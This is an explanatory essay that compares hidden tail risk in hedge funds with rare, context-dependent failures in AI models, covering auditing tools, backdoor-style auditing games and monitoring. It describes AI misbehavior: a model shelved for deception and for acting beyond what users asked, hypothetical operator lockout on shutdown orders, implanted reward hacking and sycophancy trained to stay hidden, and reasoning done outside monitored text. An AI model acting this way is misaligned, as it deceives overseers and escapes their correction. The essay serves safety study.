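# Where the financial tail-risk analogy breaks down for selecting AI behavior

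## Why hidden tail risk looks like skill in a fund, and how the argument carries over to AI

Tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss or harm. It is named after the tails of a probability distribution, the far ends that represent rare outcomes. A company that insures houses against earthquakes carries tail risk, and so does an investment fund that earns a little in most months but would lose most of its money in a market crash. The insurer knows about this risk and holds reserves against it. Tail risk is hidden when the results so far show no sign of it. This is a problem for anyone choosing among candidates by their results, because until the rare event happens, a candidate with hidden tail risk can look just like a good one.

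Economists have analyzed this problem in hedge funds, which are lightly regulated pools of money that a manager invests with wide freedom. The 2008 version of *The Hedge Fund Game*, by Foster and Young, reports nearly ten thousand such funds, with over two trillion dollars under management. The manager typically takes 1% to 2% of the money each year, plus 20% of any profit above a benchmark. Many funds gave investors only audited statements of gains and losses, and did not disclose their trading strategies or the securities and contracts they held. Investors in such a fund have to judge it by its track record, without knowing what produced the results.

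A similar worry applies to AI. A developer trains AI models, keeps the ones that behave well, and decides whether to release them. Some of the models it keeps may fail catastrophically in situations that never came up while it was watching. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes the general point that a system can perform excellently on average and still have rare, severe failures, and that the average is the wrong measure when losses have a long tail.

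### Selling insurance against a crash

A simple way for a fund to produce steady returns is to sell put options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike price, up to a certain date. Suppose a stock index stands at 100 and a fund sells puts with a strike price of 93 for a premium of half a point each. If the index stays above 93, the puts expire worthless and the fund keeps the premium. If the index drops to 80, the fund owes 13 points on each put, which equals the premiums from 26 rounds of sales. The fund is in effect insuring the buyers against a crash. Since large crashes are rare, its monthly statements show one small gain after another.

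To show how good a fund's record can look despite hidden tail risk, the MIT economist Andrew Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and ran its strategy on actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund started with $10 million and only sold puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The puts had strike prices about 7% below the market and no more than three months to expiry.

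| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Worst month | –18.3% | –8.9% |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721.3% | 367.1% |

The Sharpe ratio divides a fund's average return above the risk-free interest rate by the variability of its returns, and investors commonly read it as reward per unit of risk. A strategy that any finance student could run had twice the market's Sharpe ratio.

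The fund's monthly returns did show signs of the risk. In August 1998, when Russia's default on its government debt led investors everywhere to seek safer assets, the index fell 8.9% and the fund fell 18.3%. The fund lost another 16.2% in September. But October and November were its two best months, and it finished 1998 up 87.3%, its second-best year of the eight, so an investor reading only annual figures would have seen nothing wrong.

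### What five clean years are worth

In a simpler example, a manager makes a bet every year with a 10% chance of losing everything and a 90% chance of gaining 11.1%. A dollar invested is worth 0.9 × $1.111, or about $1, on average a year later, so the manager adds no value. But the chance of winning five years in a row is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so about 59 out of a hundred such managers can show prospective clients five straight years of 11.1% gains.

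Now suppose 20 of every 100 managers are skilled and earn the same 11.1% without ever losing, while the other 80 place the bet. After five years, all 20 skilled managers have perfect records, and so do about 47 of the gamblers. An investor who picks one of these 67 at random has a 20/67 chance of getting a skilled manager, or roughly 30%, compared with 20% at the start. Ten perfect years would raise the probability to 42%, and reaching 95% would take about 41 years.

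A clean record is weaker evidence of skill when disasters are rarer. If the bet fails only once in a hundred years and, to stay fair, pays about 1% in the other years, 95% of the gamblers survive five years, and a clean record raises the probability of skill from 20% to only 21%. Estimating the probability of a disaster directly is no quicker. Lo calculated that it takes 475 years of data to estimate, with a standard error of one percentage point, the probability of an event that happens in 5% of years.

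Choosing the best performer adds a further distortion, even without tail risk. If 30 fund managers have no skill and their results differ only by luck, Lo calculates that the best of the 30 funds will show a Sharpe ratio of 2.04 on average, slightly higher than that of Capital Decimation Partners, even though each fund's true ratio is zero. This average rises as the investor compares more funds.

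### Why pay cannot sort the managers

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how hard it is to design a manager's contract that keeps gamblers away when track records cannot separate them from skilled managers. It starts with a manager called Oz, who raises $100 million from investors and sells about 111 contracts for $100,000 each. Each contract pays its buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% probability happens within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500, so the price equals the expected payout. Oz puts the investors' money and the proceeds, about $111 million in total, into Treasury bills paying 4%, so there is always enough cash to honor the contracts.

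Each year there is a 90% chance that the buyers collect nothing and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. In the other 10% of cases, the buyers collect $111 million and the investors keep about $4.5 million of interest. Investors earn 11.2% a year after fees for as long as the fund lasts. Oz can expect to earn over $19 million in the first five years, whether or not the fund crashes.

The theorem generalizes Oz's trade. Suppose a skilled manager beats the benchmark by a factor x₁ in the first year (1.03 would mean 3% better), x₂ in the second, and so on, and let X be the product of these factors. A manager with no ability can produce the identical record with probability 1/X. To match a factor x in a given year, the manager sells contracts that pay one dollar with probability 1 – 1/x, at the fair price of 1 – 1/x dollars each. A fund of w dollars, together with the proceeds, can cover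 exactly x·w such contracts. With probability 1/x nobody collects, and the fund holds x·w dollars plus whatever the benchmark earned, just as the skilled manager's would. Otherwise it holds nothing. Multiplying the yearly probabilities gives 1/X, so smaller advantages are easier to fake. An unskilled manager can fake a 3% yearly advantage for ten years with probability 74%, and a 10% advantage with probability 39%.

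A penalty for losses big enough to deter gamblers who care only about their average gain also deters every skilled manager. Suppose the manager deposits δ dollars for every dollar in the fund, forfeits the deposit after a crash, and earns a fee φ for a good run. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and gained δ(X – 1), so would sign only if φ > δ(X – 1). A gambler collects φ with probability 1/X and loses δ with probability 1 – 1/X, so would sign if φ/X > δ(1 – 1/X). Multiplying both sides of the second condition by X gives the first.

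In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), the published version of the work, Foster and Young concluded that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on the basis of their returns alone. Postponing bonuses or letting investors take them back also fails "unless accompanied by transparency in managers' positions and strategies". The 2007 paper compares hedge funds to one-of-a-kind cars whose engines sit in locked boxes, where anyone can build a car that runs beautifully for a while and then breaks down completely. The theorem applies to a buyer who can only watch the car drive, so how far the argument carries over to AI depends on whether developers can look inside a model and understand what they find.

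*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) presents a model in which long-term contracts can deter fund managers from faking skill, even though managers can secretly take any gamble they like. Managers who want to fake skill sell disaster insurance and add some noise to the premiums so that investors cannot work out what the trade was. The contracts deter this by shifting the dates of payment according to the manager's cumulative performance. They depend on true skill becoming apparent in the long run, which is reasonable when the worst case is the collapse of one fund but not when the harm is irreversible.

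Real investors can also carry out due diligence before committing money, by asking for positions, questioning the manager about the strategy and demanding risk reports. Lo wrote that institutions such as pension funds expect to understand an investment process before they commit to it, and that most sophisticated investors manage to avoid funds that merely sell puts of this kind. He also warned that a full list of positions can still leave the risk obscure. The theorem would not fully apply to an investor who made all these checks.

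Investors who ask about a fund's risks may still get false answers. Allianz Global Investors U.S. sold an options strategy called Structured Alpha to about 114 institutional investors, including pension funds for teachers and clergy. After the market crash of March 2020 exposed the strategy's risks, the American market regulator, the SEC (2022), charged the firm and three portfolio managers with concealing those risks, and the firm agreed to pay more than $1 billion. The SEC's notice *Gregoire P. Tournant; Trevor L. Taylor; Stephen G. Bond-Nelson* puts the investors' stake at about $11 billion and the fees they paid at over $550 million. According to the Department of Justice, when investors requested documents to assess the true risk, the managers in many instances altered the data to make it look smaller. The investors' due diligence depended on information from the managers they were checking.

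### From funds to models

The AI models discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that take in text, produce text, and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Nobody writes the rules of their behavior by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes a model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. An algorithm repeatedly runs the model on examples from very large collections of data, measures its mistakes, and adjusts the weights to reduce them. In a later stage, called post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers or on scores for the model's own answers. This shapes the model's behavior, including which requests it refuses.

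Training produces a file of numbers, the weights, that the developer can copy and run as often as it likes. When the model processes an input, it uses the weights to compute intermediate numbers called activations. Weights and activations together are the model's internals. A person with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A person with white-box access can also see the internals, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood.

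Developers select throughout development, keeping some candidates and dropping others by a criterion. Each training step keeps the adjustments to the weights that improve the score. A developer with several trained versions compares their test results and carries one forward. The developer then decides whether to release the model to the public or paying customers, and sometimes decides not to. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring out in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI could act on those faults because they had appeared before release.

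With these terms in place, the parts of the fund story line up as follows.

| Fund | AI model |
|---|---|
| The investor, choosing among funds | The developer, choosing among models |
| The manager's strategy | Whatever the weights would make the model do, in every situation it could meet |
| Monthly returns | Behavior that the developer has observed, in tests and in use |
| Fees and fresh capital after a good run | High scores in training, then release and wide use |
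| The crash | A rare situation in which the model does severe harm |
| Positions | Internals |

The AI counterpart of the crash is usually called context-dependent misalignment, meaning bad behavior that appears only in particular situations. For example, a model might manage a company's servers correctly in every test, but lock out its human operators if they ordered it to stop halfway through an urgent repair. If no test combined an urgent repair with an order to stop, the model's track record would be identical to that of a model that would have stopped.

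The argument applies even if the model is not scheming. Foster and Young distinguish con artists, who know they cannot beat the market, from unskilled managers who sincerely believe they can, and observe that both produce bad outcomes for investors. Investors who select managers only by their results cannot tell the two apart. Similarly, an accidental training flaw can pass a test as easily as a deliberate deception if the test does not cover it.

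The premium is harder to carry over to AI. Selling insurance brings in income, which lifts the dangerous fund's returns above those of an honest fund with no special skill. A model with a rare flaw may gain nothing from it in ordinary use. Selection by results would then neither remove nor favor the flaw, and flawed models should be no more common among the survivors than among the candidates. The finance argument applies more strongly if the flaw and the good scores have a common source. For example, the habit of pressing on without checking back, which Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra, could plausibly help a model finish more of its test assignments and also cause the failure in an unusual one. How often training produces such a link is an empirical question about models that theorems about fund managers can't settle.

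When a fund collapses, its own investors bear most of the loss, whereas a model's failure can harm both its users and people who had no part in choosing it. A released model also runs the same weights in every conversation, so a rare situation that triggers a failure in one can trigger it again in others, until the developer notices and changes something.

### How much a clean record rules out

The rule of three estimates how high the risk of failure could be when no failure has been observed. After n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, as long as n is above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were reporting series of operations without a single death or complication, and such a record does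 not mean the risk is zero.

If each trial fails with probability p, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 – p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about –3. Any failure rate above that limit would produce at least one failure in n trials more than 95% of the time.

Five clean years in a fund are 60 clean months, so the limit is 3/60, or 5% a month, which compounds to about a 45% chance of ruin a year. The manager with a 10% chance of losing everything each year is well below that limit. Monthly statements don't tighten the limit, even though there are twelve times as many of them, because they cover the same five years as the yearly ones. The exact formula applied to five yearly results also gives 45%. Foster and Young make the equivalent point about their theorem, that requiring daily instead of yearly returns leaves the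 faker's odds unchanged.

A developer can collect far more trials than an investor can. A million test conversations without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at three in a million. That would be superb for a medical procedure, but it still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a model that goes on to hold a billion conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give an example that starts from the failure rate. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million would get a chat model to comply with a request that it should refuse. A test on a million prompts would have about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while ten billion prompts after release would include about a hundred.

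Whether 3,000 failures in a billion are tolerable depends on how bad each failure is. Three thousand rude answers would be a nuisance, but if a single failure could be a catastrophe, the limit gives no reassurance. Ordinary testing cannot easily lower it, because ruling out more than one failure per billion takes three billion trials without a failure. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie cites that figure only as an analogy, since AI has neither the accident statistics nor the well-defined failure modes that would give such a number a clear meaning.

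This reasoning assumes that the trials are independent and that the future resembles them. Sixty calm months carry little information about how a fund behaves in a panic. For AI the corresponding problem is distribution shift, a change between the situations in which a developer tested a model and those in which people use it. Ordinary use can cause it, as when customers make requests that no tester thought of or connect the model to software that did not exist when the tests ran. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. A million conversations of one kind without a failure do not establish the failure rate in another kind, and the 3/n limit does not account for the difference.

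Running more tests of the same sort does not solve this problem. Navaie argues that a general-purpose system has effectively unlimited possible inputs, so no finite set of tests can cover them. Extrapolating from existing tests also has limits. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's results on common inputs carry little information about its results on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rare results.

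## What a model's internals reveal, compared with a fund's positions

Every position in a fund is a contract with specified payoffs. An investor who had obtained the positions of Capital Decimation Partners, Lo's hypothetical fund, could have quickly calculated its loss at any level of the index from the strike prices and the number of puts sold. The investor would not have needed to wait for a crash or judge the manager's talent or honesty.

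A developer has more complete access to its model than most investors ever get to a fund. It holds every weight and can record every activation on any input. But the weights don't come with descriptions of what they do. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights, and none of them concerns shutdown orders in the way that one line of a portfolio concerns the S&P 500, because the model's behavior comes from all of them acting together. The developer can run the model in a situation to see what it does, but so can a tester with black-box access. Access to internals adds protection against hidden tail risk only if someone understands them well enough to work out what the model would do in situations that nobody has run.

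### What disclosed holdings tell investors

American rules require institutional investors, including hedge funds, with more than $100 million in certain securities to disclose their holdings every quarter. Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2017), in *Tail risk in hedge funds*, used these filings to see whether a fund's tail risk shows in what it owns. They first measured tail risk from monthly returns, as the probability that a fund has its worst months exactly when the stock market does, multiplied by the size of the fund's losses in bad months relative to the market's.

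In October 2008, the worst month for the market in the data, the funds with the highest measured tail risk did 16.8 percentage points worse than funds with none. Over the whole sample, the funds with the highest tail risk earned 4.68% a year more than those with the lowest, after adjustment for standard risk factors. One would expect this pattern from funds that sell insurance against crashes.

Agarwal and colleagues then took 793 hedge fund firms between 1996 and 2012 and computed the same measure for the stocks that each firm had disclosed, as if the firm owned nothing else. Firms with crash-prone stocks had higher tail risk. When the stocks' tail risk was one standard deviation higher, the firm's tail risk tended to be 0.07 higher, almost a fifth of the average of 0.38. But the stocks' tail risk explained only about 5% of the differences between firms. Adding the portfolio's volatility,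 its sensitivity to the market, its leverage and other characteristics raised this to 17%.

Funds do not have to report short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, or options they have sold, so the filings would omit the entire strategy of Capital Decimation Partners. The filings do show puts that a fund has bought, which protect it in a crash, and Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence that firms with more of these puts had lower tail risk.

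Signs of put selling appeared only in the funds' returns. Funds whose returns moved like those of a put seller had much higher tail risk, and this resemblance alone explained 41% of the differences in tail risk between funds. Part of that fit is automatic, since both measures come from the same monthly returns.

Holdings also change between filings. During 2008 the firms moved out of crash-prone stocks and bought more puts, so by October the holdings they had disclosed in March overstated their risk. The weights of a released model stay the same until the developer changes them. The developer can also see all of the weights, whereas funds disclose only some of their holdings. Those omissions mostly explain the weak results for disclosed holdings, which would improve if investors could see everything.

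### Bad assets that full disclosure would not expose

Even a complete list of readable contracts can hide a danger. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2010) analyzes banks that pool loans and sell claims on the pools. These claims, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), played a large part in the 2008 financial crisis. In the paper's model, each loan belongs to a class, such as mortgages from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. The bank knows which classes are worthless. Buyers don't, but they can see every loan's class and pool.

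Suppose that a CDO contains 100 loans from different classes, that a sound loan defaults half the time, and that the CDO pays out unless more than 65 of the loans default. If all the loans are sound, the CDO fails about 0.1% of the time. With five worthless loans, it fails less than 0.5% of the time. But with 30 worthless loans, the expected number of defaults rises to 65 and the CDO fails about 45% of the time. A bank that sells thousands of CDOs can put that many worthless loans in some of them and leave the rest slightly better than buyers expect. Arora and colleagues call the doctored group a "boobytrap".

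A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect the concentration of worthless classes by checking every possible group of classes to see whether any turns up too often in some set of CDOs. Pooling loans at random almost never produces such a concentration. But if 50 classes out of 1,000 are worthless, there are about 10^85 groups to check. The result rests on the conjecture that no fast method exists for the planted dense subgraph problem, which is to find an unusually dense cluster of links hidden in a random network. Cryptographers have built an encryption scheme on the difficulty of this problem, though nobody has proved that it is hard.

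The bank's advantage resembles that of someone who multiplies two prime numbers. Multiplying 7019 by 5683 takes a minute on paper, but recovering the two factors from 39,888,977 takes far longer, and for a number with a thousand digits no existing computer could do it in a reasonable time. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove that the bank tampered with the pools even after they have lost their money. Arora and colleagues also found that designing the products to make tampering unprofitable is a partial remedy, at least in their simple setting.

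Computer scientists have proved a comparable limit for faults deliberately planted in certain neural networks. Both limits concern an adversary who hides the danger so that nobody can find it. A developer that trains its own model usually faces no such adversary, unless an insider tampers with training or an outsider slips doctored text into the data. Accidental faults may be easier to find, but these theorems don't show whether they are.

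### How auditors read a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each one produces a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. Auditors try to interpret these lists, which are called activations.

The simplest tool is a probe. To build a probe for lying, an auditor collects examples of the model lying and telling the truth, runs the model on them and records the activations at one layer. The auditor then fits a formula that multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results, so that the total is high for lies and low for true statements. The formula can then score new conversations with very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. But the auditor has to know in advance what to look for and have examples of it.

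A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labeled examples, to rewrite each activation as the sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. A person or, more often, another language model looks at the texts in which a feature is active and gives it a label such as "criticism of government regulation". An auditor can then run a suspect model on some prompts and see which features are active.

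The dictionary depends on the text used to build it. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that if the inputs that trigger a catastrophe are rare, the autoencoder's training data will probably contain none of them, so the dictionary may lack the features that matter most.

Steering changes a model's activations. The auditor takes two texts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, and subtracts the model's activations on the dishonest answer from those on the honest one. Adding this difference to the activations while the model answers a new question pushes it toward honesty, if the difference captures honesty. If the answers change, the auditor has evidence that this direction in the activations influences behavior. A probe alone cannot provide that evidence because it only reads activations.

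A newer method turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the words must carry. However, the training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, only accurate reconstruction. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the describing copy can make up thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which words. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of recent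 research, considers the method already useful for suggesting hypotheses, as long as auditors test them by other means.

All of these tools work on activations, which a model produces only while it processes a particular input. The model in the earlier example would lock out its operators if they interrupted an urgent repair, but an auditor who never runs that scenario will not see the activations that go with it. The tools can still expose the flaw if it leaves a trace in the activations on other inputs. Methods for calculating the probability of failure from the weights, without finding an input that causes it, had not beaten sampling methods in the experiments that the Alignment Research Center described.

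### Testing auditors on known faults

Researchers test these tools with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret fault and another group tries to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue, and conceal, an objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring of its work instead of doing the work well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

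Games with human teams don't provide much data, because four teams are too few to compare a dozen tools and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time, and built 56 models for it to investigate.

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. These include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, favoring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. To implant the behaviors, Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behavior. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing how evaluators had observed the behavior in the model.

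Many of the resulting models readily described their hidden behavior when asked, which would have made the game too easy, so the researchers trained all of them to stop. Half learned by imitating answers with the revealing parts removed. The other half went through a stronger procedure that also penalized revealing answers. Each of the 14 behaviors appears in four models.

The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent did 16 runs for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 runs in total.

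The best tools were black-box techniques that make a model write something other than a normal answer. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. The agent used these techniques poorly on its own, so Sheshadri and colleagues also made versions in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the results.

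| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, in batches | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Any of the three techniques without a helper model | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
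| Steering toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped the agent on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. Its average success rate on these models was 46.9% with the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same concealment training. On models that received the stronger concealment training, they lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points.

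Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model expressed skepticism about proposals to regulate AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and identified the behavior in 8 runs. Two of the black-box techniques, run in batches, each identified it in 15.

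The hardest group combined learning from conversations with the stronger concealment. The average success rate there was 22.2%, and no tool raised the agent's results by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.

These rates allow a rough comparison with a fund's track record. In the earlier example of managers who bet everything each year, five clean years multiplied the odds that a manager was skilled by 1.7. A clean result from an audit that finds 58% of faults and never raises a false alarm would multiply the odds that a model has no such fault by 1/0.42, or 2.4. For the hardest group, where the rate is 22%, it would multiply them by only 1.3. Repeating the same audit would add less than these figures suggest, because the agent nearly always found some faults and rarely found others. With chat alone, it identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but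 it identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17.

Using several different tools should help more than using the same one repeatedly. Petri had a lower success rate than chat alone, but its reports led the agent to the deferential models in 41 of 64 runs.

The term "black-box" also obscures how much more access a developer has than an ordinary customer. A developer can always make the model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation, which a customer of a chat service usually cannot do. An investor with similar access could place a manager in any market, start a trade on the manager's behalf, and watch what happened next. So even if internals were useless for auditing, the developer would still be far better placed than an investor who sees only monthly returns.

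### Why useful evidence did not always help

Before the full investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool on its own. They collected its output on a fixed set of prompts and asked a language model to guess the hidden behavior from this output alone. They also checked how often individual outputs contained strong evidence. Tools that did well here often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

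One cause was that the agent ignored tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. When it could prefill the model's response, it tended to supply opening words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

Misleading output did more damage. When the agent steered models toward honesty, they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. On the easiest group of models, the agent did 11 percentage points worse with honesty steering than with chat alone. An investor who demanded more and more risk reports could have the same problem if most of them contained warnings about harmless positions.

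The agent also failed to draw conclusions from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed active features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed directly at the fault, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The researchers already knew the fault in their stand-alone tests, so they could easily recognize that a clue fit it, whereas the agent had to think of the fault first.

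This is the closest the experiment comes to Lo's warning that a fund's risk can be hard to see even from a full list of its positions. The gap may narrow as agents improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues used it, and they expect more capable agents to depend less on help with their tools.

White-box methods have also advanced since AuditBench appeared in February 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported in May that agents with natural language autoencoders did better than comparison methods at investigating an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The new version more reliably picks out the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, though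 they presented this as early work. AuditBench's ranking of tools may therefore be out of date, but its warning that a tool needs testing in a complete investigation also applies to the newer ones.

### From implanted faults to natural ones

An implanted fault differs from one that arises by accident in training, and some of the differences make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behavior with a short, narrow course of extra training. Earlier research had shown that such training changes a small, readable part of the activations. A fault that emerges gradually from months of varied training might leave no such mark. But Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their models to hide the faults, and models with accidental faults have usually had no such training.

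The games are also designed with something to find. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, and the agent gets ten guesses. An auditor deciding on a real release doesn't know whether the model has a fault. If the audit raises ten suspicions about a sound model, someone has to investigate all ten. If the model does have a fault, a developer in a hurry may dismiss the one correct suspicion along with the false ones. AuditBench's success rates measure how many implanted faults an audit finds, but not the harm from false alarms.

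Most of the 14 behaviors are also too frequent or too mild to represent a rare catastrophe. The nearest match is the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, since its fault appears only with a particular kind of user. The agent rarely found this fault with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. On the models with weaker concealment training, the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs using batched user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

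That success depended on how the model acquired the fault. It had trained on material in which Anthropic researchers appeared often, and it reproduced some of that material. The operator lockout in the earlier example might have no such source. A model could learn a general habit of finishing tasks without any training example that combined an urgent repair with an order to stop, so it would have no telltale text to reproduce. The habit might still show in its activations, but the auditor would have to realize that it could lead to a lockout.

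Anthropic has also tested its own audits. "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", published on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026, describes an experiment on models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it. Catching an overt saboteur is a useful minimum test for an audit, but such a model is the opposite of one whose track record looks clean.

Some evidence comes from faults that nobody implanted. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear signal in the activations accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect it in real time. Reward hacking is common enough to provide plenty of examples for fitting a probe, but there are none for a fault that has not yet appeared.

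### How developers use internals before and after release

Developers already use internals when they assess a model for release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The autoencoders' descriptions of the model's internals helped explain safety-relevant behaviors and revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The auditors thus used internals mainly to interpret behavior they had seen or to question results that looked good.

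System cards, the documents that accompany new models, give another reason to examine a model's internals. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of trouble. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 as evidence that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, auditors who read only text will miss more of it.

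Probes can also run while a model is in use. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of OpenAI's system for monitoring its models inside the company, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. This avoids part of the coverage problem, since the probe reads the model's activations when the rare situation occurs. The probe still has to detect problems in circumstances unlike its training examples, and the response has to come before the model does serious harm. A fund investor has no comparable way to monitor a manager's thinking during a crash and stop the trades in time.

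In the same update, dated December 3, 2026, Lindsey set out new priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team. For years its main aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms completely, by breaking the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. If anyone achieved that, a developer could read the weights much like a list of contracts and work out how the model would behave in situations the developer had never tested.

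The team now focuses on work it expects to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behavior that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, and to trace unwanted behavior to its causes. Lindsey says investigations of recent incidents, including AI systems' attacks on real computer systems, often depended on what a model was thinking when it acted. The team also continues basic research on how models think and how training generalizes.

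Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and toward problems where the team can measure progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in an interview on the race to read AI minds that the idea of fully understanding a model had not really worked out. He saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's internals to give the robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability.

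## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

In an ordinary stress test, a bank picks a bad scenario, such as a deep recession, and works out how much it would lose. In a reverse stress test, it starts from its own failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. Anyone who knows the positions of a fund that sells puts can do this with one subtraction. If the strike price is 93 and the fund has 10 points of capital behind each put, it loses all of it when the index falls to 83.

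Nobody can yet start from a catastrophe and calculate backwards through a large AI model's billions of weights to the inputs that would cause it. But a developer can try millions of inputs, using the results so far to choose the next ones. Researchers call this adversarial search, or red teaming. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion takes three billion random trials without a failure, so a search that goes straight to the dangerous inputs could greatly reduce the testing needed. However, failures found this way don't show how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

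### How guided search finds failures sooner

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much faster a guided search could be than random testing. They tested two kinds of AI agent in simulators. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell over.

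Random testing took about 1,000 runs to find the first failure of a typical driving agent, and about 110,000 runs to find the first failure of a typical humanoid agent. A tester who stopped after 50,000 humanoid runs would have had about a 63% chance of seeing no failures.

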